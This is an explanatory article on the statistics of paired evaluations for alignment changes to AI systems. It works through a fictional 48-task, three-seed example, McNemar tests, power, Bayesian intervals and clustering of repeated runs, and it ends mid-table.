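# What paired alignment comparisons on 48 tasks and three seeds can show

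## How the design works

In a paired evaluation, researchers run two versions of an AI system on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Developers use small paired evaluations to check an alignment change, which is meant to make a system behave more as its developers and users intend. The change may be further training on human preferences, a new set of standing instructions or a filter on the system's answers. The evaluation compares the changed version with the baseline, which is the system before the change.

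Suppose the experiment has 48 tasks and three seeds. Each task is deterministic, meaning that it has a fixed input and a programmed check that returns pass or fail, such as a coding problem with a set of unit tests. A seed is a number that fixes a source of randomness, so a program makes the same random choices each time it uses the same seed. Each version attempts every task once under each seed. Each attempt is called a run, so there are 48 × 3 = 144 runs per version and 144 pairs of outcomes, each pair sharing a task and a seed number. The 48-by-3 design is illustrative. It is not an established protocol and does not come from any known published study.

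### A constructed example

The data below are fictional and tidier than most real results. They compare one baseline model with one changed model, and the seeds control how each model samples its answers. A 1 means a pass and a 0 means a fail.

| Number of tasks | Baseline, seeds 1 to 3 | Changed version, seeds 1 to 3 | Baseline passes | Changed version passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 102 | 102 |
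| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **48** | | | **111 of 144 (77.1%)** | **123 of 144 (85.4%)** |

The changed version passes 12 more runs than the baseline, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. On the three seeds, the baseline passes 38, 37 and 36 tasks, and the changed version passes 41, 42 and 40.

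These totals don't show how the 12-run difference came about. In 104 pairs both versions pass, and in 14 both fail. The other 26 are discordant pairs, in which only one version passes. Of these, 19 are gains, in which the changed version passes, and 7 are regressions, in which the baseline passes. The same totals could have come from 12 gains and no regressions, or from as many as 33 gains and 21 regressions, and a developer would have good reason to treat those cases differently.

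### Why both versions get the same tasks

Tasks differ in difficulty. If researchers gave each version its own 48 tasks, the changed version might score higher merely because it drew the easier set. Giving both the same tasks removes that piece of luck, and a standard identity shows by how much. Write A for the changed version's result on a task and B for the baseline's, each 1 or 0. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

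The variance, Var, measures how widely results spread across tasks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the two versions run on separate sets of tasks, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up.

Under seed 1 of the constructed example, the changed version passes 41 tasks, the baseline passes 38, and both pass 35. Var(A) is 41/48 × 7/48, or about 0.125, and Var(B) is 38/48 × 10/48, or about 0.165. The covariance is 35/48 − (41/48 × 38/48), or about 0.053. The variance of the difference would therefore be about 0.29 per task with separate task sets, but is about 0.18 with the paired design, a reduction of 37%.

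Savings of about this size occur in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, for 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever practical, because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are hard. Two versions of the same model should agree even more closely, unless the alignment change was drastic.

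### What the three seeds may govern

A results table with columns for seeds 1, 2 and 3 can come from three quite different experiments.

In one of them, the seeds control training. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, so repeating the alignment training under three seeds produces three changed models from one recipe. Together their results are evidence about the recipe, whereas a single training run supports claims only about the model it produced. Results can vary widely between seeds. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models improve themselves, scored models from three training seeds on the same 175 problems. For a method based on majority voting, seed 0 gave 20 learned problems and 11 corrupted ones, but the other two seeds gave more corrupted problems than learned ones (29 to 19 and 24 to 18). Anyone who had trained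 only with seed 0 would have reported an improvement. The baseline is often a single existing model, in which case all three changed models are compared with that same model.

Seeds may instead control how answers are sampled, as they do in the constructed example. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. Three sampling seeds give three answers to each task from the same trained model. These answers measure how reliably this model passes these tasks at these settings, but not what a second training run would have produced.

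Giving each combination of task and pass its own sampling seed prevents a dependence between task results that arises when the evaluator sets the seed once per pass. If all 48 tasks in the first pass use seed 1, for example, they all receive the same stream of random numbers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, measured the effect on multiple-choice questions, where a draw that favours the letter B at some step favours it in every question whose answer letter appears at that step. When all questions in a pass shared a seed, the mix of answer letters from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, varied between passes 11.8 times as much as it did after shuffling. When each answer had its own seed, the ratio was 1.03. The number of correct answers per pass did not vary more than usual, because a pass that favoured B gained correct answers where B was right and lost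 them elsewhere. An evaluator who looks only at total scores would therefore miss the problem.

Third, the seeds may determine the tasks themselves, as when a program uses a seed to set the particulars of a scheduling problem or arithmetic question. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts or asks for clarification when it should. It uses three generator seeds for each of four problem types and three sizes, and exact solvers supply the right decisions. Each model answered each of the 4,320 prompts once, which makes 1,440 answers per seed. A 48-by-3 experiment of this kind has 144 different tasks, because task 7 under seed 1 and task 7 under seed 2 share only a template. The results extend to other tasks from the same generator, but because each model answers each task only once, they cannot separate a hard task from an unlucky answer.

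### Equal seed numbers, different random paths

The two versions in each pair in the table share a task and a seed number, but for answer sampling, the shared seed gives them the same luck only until their answers differ. A common sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Two identical models with the same random numbers will write identical answers. An alignment change shifts the probabilities, so sooner or later the same random numbers select a different token. After that, the two versions are continuing different texts, and the shared numbers apply to unrelated choices.

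In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied how much sharing random numbers helps when comparing two different models. Their method feeds the same random numbers to two models with the same token vocabulary. For sufficiently similar models, it needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach a given precision. For very different models, the scores had essentially no correlation beyond what the tasks produce, and sharing random numbers brought no benefit. The researchers expect fine-tuned versions of one model to be similar enough to benefit. That would include many alignment changes, but an evaluator has to measure the correlation to check.

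Their theory also shows how sharing random numbers affects gains and regressions. On a task with two possible one-token answers, the baseline might pass 60% of the time and the changed version 70%. With independent random numbers, a pair is a gain with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and a regression with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With shared random numbers and a suitable sampler, gains have probability 0.10 and regressions never occur. The net improvement is 0.10 in both cases, so the number of regressions on unstable tasks depends partly on how the evaluator handled the seeds. In the constructed example, relabelling the changed version's seeds could turn 19 gains and 7 regressions into as many as 21 and 9 without changing any pass total.

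Seeds have more effect when they control a simulated world around the system. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models act as planners in a simulated market, and matched seeds give each experimental condition the same draws of incidents, noise and market movements. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), pairing helps only if outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated across conditions. If they are uncorrelated, the paired analysis is no more precise than an unpaired one. Interactive tasks can weaken that correlation because a system's choices change what it encounters next. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) matched episodes in which agents made their own choices with episodes that followed a prescribed sequence. In a two-stage choice task, the second-stage options differed between the matched episodes in 66.6% of rounds.

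### Deterministic tasks and deterministic systems

A deterministic task always has the same input and the same check, but the system attempting it may still answer differently each time. In the constructed example, the baseline passes one of the unstable tasks under seeds 1 and 2 and fails it under seed 3, although neither the task nor the model has changed.

A system is nearly deterministic when the evaluator sets its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how likely the sampler is to pick a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so the seed has no effect. If decoding is fully deterministic, three sampling seeds give the same result three times, and each version's 144 runs contain only 48 distinct results. Real installations can still vary, and Ali saw slight differences between restarts of the same software even with deterministic settings.

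Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the zero setting is itself the object of study. Suppose a model's chances of passing true-or-false tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, a task with a 51% chance becomes a certain pass and one with a 49% chance a certain fail, which raises the variance between tasks to 1/4. This removes the randomness within tasks but triples the variance between them, and further runs cannot reduce that variance.

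### Claims about 48 tasks and claims about a kind of task

A fixed-task claim is about these 48 tasks only: the changed version passes more of them than the baseline does. A task-population claim is about the wider kind of task that the 48 are supposed to sample, such as coding problems of a certain difficulty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction. The trade publication Executive Gov summarises "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across a broader population of similar ones.

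The two claims need different evidence. Kotawala points out that unless the prompts are a sample from something larger, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. That is right for the recorded outcomes, where 123 is more than 111. But a claim about how often each version would pass the same tasks if it answered them again still has to allow for chance variation in the sampled answers.

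Miller's analysis separates the two sources of uncertainty. With n tasks and K runs per task, the variance of one version's average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n,

where x is a task's underlying pass rate and E[σ²] is the average variance between runs of the same task. A task-population claim has to carry both terms. A fixed-task claim drops Var(x), because the tasks would be the same in any repetition. Additional sampling seeds increase K and so shrink only the part that comes from the answers.

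A claim about a task population also needs a clear description of that population and tasks that represent it. Forty-eight tasks that a developer chose because the baseline did badly on them are a poor sample of coding problems in general. Tasks that share a source text or codebase provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision.

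### P-values, confidence intervals and power

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no true effect and the test's assumptions held. It is not the probability that the change had no effect.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true difference in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. A wide interval means the data are consistent with effects of very different sizes, sometimes including both a benefit and a harm.

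Power is the probability that a test will detect a true difference of a stated size. An experiment with 80% power to detect a ten-point difference would miss a real difference of that size one time in five.

Readers often misinterpret these terms. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the misinterpretations. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found the errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. One of these errors is assuming that a statistically significant effect is large.

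Each definition refers to repetitions of the experiment, so its value depends on what each repetition samples anew. In the constructed example, a repetition could sample new answers to the same 48 tasks, or a new set of 48 tasks as well. If the true effect of the change varies by task, sampling new tasks adds that variation to the uncertainty and widens the interval.

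## What 48 paired tasks can detect

Under seed 1 of the constructed example, the changed version passes 41 of the 48 tasks and the baseline passes 38. Six tasks are gains, three are regressions, and the other 39 have the same outcome under both versions. A developer needs to know how likely a change with no real effect is to produce such a result, and how large a real effect must be to be likely to show up in 48 tasks. The calculations below use one outcome per task and version, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome and can't replace extra tasks.

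### McNemar's exact test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, which are the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't affect the difference between the totals, because they add the same amount to each.

If the change has no overall effect, a task on which the versions disagree is as likely to be a gain as a regression. Each discordant pair then behaves like the toss of a fair coin. With d discordant pairs, the chance of exactly k regressions is C(d, k) / 2^d, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of d. The two-sided p-value adds up the chances of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. If c is the smaller of the two counts, then

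p = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, c)] / 2^d.

For six gains and three regressions, the sum in brackets is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130, and p is 2 × 130/512, or 0.51. A change with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

Even five gains and no regressions give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, so no result with five or fewer discordant pairs can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. For each number of regressions, the table gives the fewest gains needed for a p-value below 0.05.

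| Regressions | Fewest gains for p < 0.05 | Exact p-value | Net difference on 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 14.6 points |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 16.7 points |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 18.8 points |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 | 18.8 points |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 | 20.8 points |

An observed improvement of less than 12.5 points can't be significant on 48 tasks, whatever the mix of gains and regressions. At 12.5 points or more, significance can depend on the mix. A rise from 30 passes to 38 is significant with ten gains and two regressions (p = 0.039) but not with twelve gains and four regressions (p = 0.077). Readers therefore can't run the test from the two pass totals alone.

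### The mid-p alternative

The exact test's false positive rate never exceeds the stated rate and is usually well below it. The test counts whole pairs, so only certain p-values are possible. With eight discordant pairs, an 8–0 split gives a p-value of 0.008 and a 7–1 split gives 0.070, so a developer who uses the 0.05 threshold is in effect using 0.008. If the change has no effect and each task has a 20% chance of being discordant, the exact test on 48 tasks gives a false positive about 2.2% of the time.

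Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is so conservative that it loses too much power, and they advise against ever using it. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true effect, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%. For 35 to 60 pairs, the rate averaged 3.7%, compared with 2.1% for the exact test.

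When gains outnumber regressions, the mid-p value equals the exact p-value for the same result with one more gain. Every entry in the table's second column therefore falls by one, and five gains with no regressions are enough. In a medical example from Fagerland and colleagues, 21 children had stem cell transplants. Seven developed an airway problem and another recovered from one. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so only the mid-p value is below 0.05.

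*TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to assess clinical AI models, reports that analysts often prefer the mid-p version of the McNemar test for small and moderate samples. However, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that runs the exact version below 25 discordant pairs, which covers most comparisons on 48 tasks. Either choice is defensible. The exact test guarantees its error rate, while mid-p has no such guarantee but has performed well across many scenarios. The developer has to choose before seeing the results, because the choice determines whether a 5–0 split counts as significant.

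### The minimum detectable effect

The table shows which observed results would be significant. To plan an experiment, a developer needs to know how large the true difference must be to usually produce a significant one. The standard formula treats the average difference across tasks as approximately normal, with a standard error of sd/√n, where sd is the standard deviation of the task differences and n is the number of tasks.

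A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, random variation would put the observed one below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. For 48 tasks, this gives

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × sd / √48 = 2.80 × sd / √48.

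The standard deviation depends mainly on how often the versions disagree. Each task contributes +1 for a gain, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. If the versions disagree on a share q of tasks and the true difference is δ, the variance is q − δ². Putting this into the formula and solving for δ gives the following values.

| Share of tasks discordant | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 10% | none (the formula gives 11.9 points, but at most 10 are possible) |
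| 15% | 14.5 points |
| 20% | 16.8 points |
| 30% | 20.5 points |
| 40% | 23.7 points |

The net difference can't be larger than the share of discordant tasks, so the largest possible difference in the 10% row is 10 percentage points, with gains on 10% of tasks and no regressions. Even that difference is too small to detect with 80% power.

These figures are approximate, but the power of the coin-toss test can be calculated exactly. Suppose each task has an 18.5% chance of being a gain and a 1.5% chance of being a regression, so the true difference is 17 points and 20% of tasks are discordant on average. The exact calculation finds the chance of a significant split for each possible number of discordant pairs, then averages these chances, weighted by how likely each number is. Power is about 73% for the exact test and 82% for the mid-p test. The exact test would need a true difference of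 about 18 points to reach 80% power. If 10% of tasks are discordant and none are regressions, its power is only 35%, because a significant result requires at least six gains and the expected number is 4.8.

The exact test's shortfall persists in larger experiments. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 tasks with differences that should have given 80% power, and found a median power of 76% for the exact test and 79% for mid-p.

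The share of discordant tasks is hard to predict. An alignment change that alters a few refusals may leave the outcomes of nearly all coding tasks unchanged, while a new system prompt might change a third of them. Fagerland and colleagues considered pairs whose outcomes agreed less often than those of two versions of one model probably would. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs across their scenarios, and the mid-p test needed 43. They warn against using these averages to plan a study, since power depends heavily on the pass rates and on how closely the paired outcomes agree.

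A pilot run or a comparison of earlier versions can supply an estimate of the discordant share. Calculating power after the experiment from the observed difference doesn't help. Kotawala shows that, for a single comparison, a ratio of this kind only restates the test statistic and adds no information beyond the p-value.

### How many tasks a smaller effect requires

Turning the formula around gives the number of tasks needed to detect a chosen difference. For pass-or-fail results this is the McNemar–Connor formula, which R. J. Connor published in 1987:

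n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sd² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true pass rates. If the correlation between the versions' outcomes is r, the earlier identity for the variance of a paired difference becomes

sd² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Kotawala considers pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the paired difference is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.14, or about 0.327. Dividing by 0.05² and multiplying by 2.80² gives a required sample of 1,028 tasks. With 48 tasks, the power to detect the same five-point difference is about 9% under the normal approximation.

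One shortcut is to take the number of tasks that two separate samples would need and multiply it by 1 − r to allow for pairing. For these pass rates, separate samples would need about 1,471 tasks per version, so the shortcut gives 1,030, which is close to the right answer. Kotawala warns that the shortcut gives only half as many tasks, 515, if the starting formula includes the variance of just one version's results.

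Required sample sizes rise roughly with the inverse square of the effect. If 20% of tasks are discordant, the formula gives about 150 tasks for detecting a ten-point difference, 620 for five points and 3,900 for two. Miller's figures for graded scores are on a similar scale. Under his assumptions, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. With 48 questions, the smallest detectable difference under the same assumptions would be about 13.5 points.

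Card, Henderson and colleagues made this argument in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which estimated minimum detectable effects for the language benchmarks of the time. The smallest benchmark had 147 test examples and a minimum detectable effect of about 5.3 points, while the improvements papers had claimed on it averaged 1.7 points.

### Why significant results overstate the effect

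With low power, significant results also tend to overstate the true improvement. Suppose each task has a 15% chance of being a gain and a 5% chance of being a regression, so the true improvement is ten points. The exact test on 48 tasks would find a significant improvement about 23% of the time. An improvement must be at least 12.5 points to be significant, so every one of those estimates would be too high. They would average about 18 points, 1.8 times the true improvement.

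The overstatement comes from selection. Random variation adds a few gains in some experiments and removes a few in others, and only the experiments where it added some pass the significance threshold. A developer who tries several alignment changes and reports the significant ones will overstate the improvements, even if they run every experiment honestly and calculate everything correctly.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), a methods paper for psychologists, calls this factor of overestimation the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. It also defines the Type S (sign) error, the chance that an estimate points in the wrong direction. Both get worse as the true effect shrinks. If each task has a 12% chance of a gain and an 8% chance of a regression, the true improvement is four points. Fewer than 5% of experiments on 48 tasks would then give a significant result. The estimates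 in those experiments would all be at least three times too large in magnitude, and about one in 25 of them would show the changed version doing worse.

A significant result on 48 tasks is better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. If the developer repeats the comparison on new tasks, the improvement will probably be smaller. More tasks reduce this overestimation, because a well-powered experiment detects most real effects even when chance hasn't exaggerated them.

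### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average task difference. For the six gains and three regressions, the difference and its standard error are both 6.25 points, so the interval runs from −6.0 to 18.5 points. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Forty-eight results may be too few, particularly when most of the task differences are zero. With four gains and no regressions, for example, the normal interval runs from 0.4 to 16.2 points, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value is 0.125. If the versions agree on every task, the interval has zero width, even though the versions may still differ. If each task had a 6% chance of being discordant,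 about one experiment in 20 would show no discordant pairs.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They disagree with Miller, who recommends standard errors from the theorem as the general method. They accept that the theorem works for thousands of questions, and they don't claim a fixed size at which it starts to work.

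Their evidence comes from simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where the true pass rates are known, so they could count how often each interval contained the true value. For a single model tested on 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. For paired comparisons on small evaluations, the normal intervals and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, fell well short of their stated coverage, while the Bayesian intervals stayed close to theirs.

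A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths before the data arrive, and uses the data to update it. For a paired comparison, the method of Bowyer and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior.
2. Give each combination a weight equal to the probability that it would produce the observed numbers of gains, regressions, joint passes and joint failures.
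3. Resample the combinations according to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the resulting differences in pass rate.

Given the model and the prior, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying inside the resulting credible interval. Many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. The same posterior draws give the probability that one version is better than the other.

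The Bayesian method's advantage in the simulations is less clear when the two true pass rates are close. That case matters most here because an alignment change will often move a pass rate by only a few points. When the true rates were equal, the paired Bayesian and paired normal intervals had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian advantage grew as the difference between the rates increased. The main simulations also helped the Bayesian method by drawing the true pass rates from the distribution it used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested other distributions too, and found that the Bayesian intervals approached their stated coverage at least as quickly as the normal ones.

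### What a prior can add

A prior can supply information that 48 tasks don't contain. If a developer has tried 20 similar changes and none moved the pass rate by more than five points, an observed improvement of 18 points is probably mostly luck. A prior concentrated on small differences would pull the estimate down, counteracting the exaggeration in statistically significant estimates.

The default prior of Bowyer and colleagues doesn't do this. It makes every pass rate equally likely for each version, which implies a 64% chance that their pass rates differ by more than 20 points. That is far too high for two versions of one model, but the researchers deliberately chose broad priors so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars. They caution that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that a badly chosen prior introduces bias.

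With few discordant pairs, the choice of prior can noticeably change the result. Consider a simple model based only on the share of discordant tasks that are gains. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, six gains and three regressions give an 83% probability that gains are more common than regressions. A sceptical prior, equivalent to having already seen nine gains and nine regressions, lowers this to 71%. The exact p-value for the same data is 0.51. Reporting an "83% probability of improvement" would make the evidence sound much stronger than it is, since it comes from only nine tasks.

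Nor can a prior on the pass rates make 48 hand-picked tasks representative of a wider kind.

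## What three seeds add

The calculations for 48 tasks used one outcome per task and version. Running all three seeds gives 144 pairs, but rarely three times as much information. How much it adds depends on where the variation in the results comes from.

### Variation between tasks, seeds and runs

Statisticians split the difference between the versions on one task under one seed (+1, −1 or 0, as before) into parts:

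difference = average effect + task effect + seed effect + residual.

The task effect is how much more (or less) the change helps on this task than on the average task, whatever the seed. The seed effect is how much one seed raises or lowers the differences on all tasks together. The residual is everything else, including the luck of a single answer. If these parts vary independently, with variances V(task), V(seed) and V(residual), then

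Var(mean difference) = V(task)/48 + V(seed)/3 + V(residual)/144.

Running a hundred seeds on the same 48 tasks would not change V(task)/48. V(seed)/3 would also stay the same if a thousand tasks were added but run with the same three seeds.

The size of the seed term depends on what the seeds control. If they control training, one seed may produce a poor model that does worse on every task. If each answer has its own sampling seed, nothing links the answers in one pass, so the seed term should be close to zero. If the seeds generate the tasks, the formula applies to the 48 templates instead.

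In the constructed example, where the seeds control sampling, an analysis of variance gives a V(task) of 0.163, a V(seed) of 0.00015 and a V(residual) of 0.0137. The 8.3-point improvement has a standard error of 6.0 points, and the task term makes up 96% of the variance of that estimate. The standard error would have been about 6.2 points with one seed and would be 5.8 with unlimited seeds. Extra seeds reduce it only slightly because nearly every task has the same outcome with every seed.

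Using three seeds helps more when answers to the same task vary between runs. In an example from Miller, each version's answers have a variance of 1/6 within tasks, and the difference in underlying pass rates has a variance of 1/9 between tasks. With 48 tasks, the minimum detectable effect would be about 27 percentage points with one run per task, 19 with three and 13.5 with an unlimited number.

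*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more items and repetitions (here, tasks and seeds) doesn't reduce the error introduced by choosing one temperature or one scoring method. The paper recommends reporting how much the result changes under other choices.

### Why 144 runs are not 144 observations

On 46 of the 48 tasks in the example, all three seeds give the same difference. The 19 gains come from only seven tasks, and the 7 regressions come from three. Counting every run separately treats one task that improves on all three seeds as three independent pieces of evidence.

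Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variation that lies between tasks, measures how closely the runs of one task repeat each other. The average of three runs has (1 + 2 × ICC)/3 times the variance of a single run. The experiment is therefore worth

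effective sample size = 144 / (1 + 2 × ICC)

independent runs. With an ICC of 0, all 144 runs count in full. With an ICC of 0.5, they are worth 72. With an ICC of 1, they are worth 48, because seeds 2 and 3 only repeat seed 1. The ICC in the constructed example is 0.92, so its 144 pairs are worth about 51.

Miller's clustered standard error makes the same correction directly from the results:

1. Subtract the average difference, 1/12, from each of the 144 differences.
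2. Add up the three remainders for each task and square the sum.
3. Add the 48 squares, take the square root and divide by 144.

In the example, the squares add up to 71, so the standard error is √71/144, or 5.9 points. The ordinary formula squares each of the 144 remainders separately. Those squares add up to 25, which gives √25/144, or 3.5 points. The clustered standard error is larger because runs of the same task tend to deviate in the same direction, and their deviations add up before they are squared.

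When every task has the same number of runs, an evaluator can get nearly the same answer by averaging each task's runs and applying the ordinary formula to the 48 averages. For the same purpose, the Python library that Chandrahas describes offers a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks along with all their runs.

### The ICC of scores and the ICC of differences

The ICC in these formulas must be that of the paired differences, which can be much lower than the ICC of one model's scores. Suppose each version's scores have a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.05 between runs, so that each version has an ICC of 0.75, and the versions' underlying pass rates have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. Taking differences removes most of the task variance and leaves 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.03. It doesn't remove the variance between runs, which adds up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 if the versions sample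 their answers independently. The ICC of the differences is therefore 0.03/0.13, or 0.23, which gives an effective sample size of 99. Using the single-version ICC would give 58.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about the value of repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, examined single-model scores on programming problems and found that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models and found that variation between answers usually exceeded variation between questions, so averaging over repeated answers could increase power considerably. A developer comparing two versions of one model is also comparing a pair, as Wang did, but the constructed example shows that the ICC of differences can still be high.

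The ICC also determines how to divide a budget between tasks and seeds. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money:

runs per task = √[(run variance / task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)].

In the constructed example, three runs per task would be best only if a new task cost about 100 times as much as a pair of runs. With an ICC of 0.23, three runs would be best if a new task cost about three times as much as a pair. If tasks cost nothing to write, it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each. However, one run per task isn't enough to estimate the ICC, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, then spending most of the money on new tasks.

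### Which claim needs clustering

Whether to group runs by task when computing standard errors depends on the claim. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers can't decide this from the data alone and also need to know whether the population contains groups that are missing from the sample. In one of their simulations, a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of a population's 100 groups and lowered it by 1 in the rest. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was correct because the random sample of about 100,000 units included members of every group.

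In a paired evaluation, the tasks are the groups. A fixed-task claim covers every group in the experiment, but a task-population claim also covers tasks the experiment never used, so it needs clustering. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* gives a similar example in which each mouse receives two treatments twice. Counting one mouse's four measurements as independent can raise the false positive rate if the researchers want to learn about more than that mouse. The same applies to the six results from a task that both versions attempt three times.

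In the constructed example, the standard error is 5.9 points if the claim is about new tasks and about 1.0 point if it is about new answers to the same tasks. Pooling all 144 runs gives 3.5 points, which is too small for the first claim and too large for the second. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Their pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

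### Treating the three seeds as the sample

If the seeds control training, a developer may want to know whether the alignment recipe would help again with a fourth seed. The sample for that question is three trained models, however many tasks each one attempts. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies with the same structure, in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. In an alignment experiment, the trained model corresponds to the treated parent and its answers correspond to the offspring. Only 22% of the animal studies replicated the unit that received the treatment.

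The simplest analysis reduces each seed to its net difference, which in the example gives +3, +5 and +4 tasks. A sign-flip test calculates how often a total at least this large, in either direction, would occur if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Three differences have 2³ = 8 possible sign patterns. When all three differences have the same sign, only that pattern and its mirror image give a total as large as the observed one, so p is 2/8, or 0.25. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with three seeds, even if every seed shows an improvement of 40 tasks.

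The lowest possible p-value is 0.125 with four seeds, 0.063 with five and 0.031 with six, so a result needs at least six seeds to fall below the 0.05 threshold. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the same minimum of six for any test that flips the signs of group-level estimates. The theory behind these tests, developed in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2017), relies on symmetry, meaning that without an effect, a difference of +4 must be as likely as one of −4.

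A t test can give a much lower p-value because it also assumes that the seed differences follow a normal distribution. For three seeds, the 95% interval extends 4.30/√3 = 2.48 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Ten seeds would reduce that to 0.72. In the example, the mean is 4 tasks and the standard deviation is 1, so the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 tasks and p is 0.020.

Three observations are too few to check the assumption of normality, and small changes in them can change the p-value a lot. Differences of +2, +5 and +5 have the same total as +3, +5 and +4, but give a p-value of 0.057. The problem is worse when sampling at temperature zero, because all three seeds may produce the same answers. The standard deviation and the width of the interval would then be zero, and the result would look completely certain even though it came from what is really a single pass through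 the tasks.

### Four analyses of the same results

The constructed example can yield a p-value of 0.020 or 0.25, depending on what the analyst counts as an observation.

| Analysis | Observations | p-value | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar test, treating runs as independent | 144 pairs | 0.029 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
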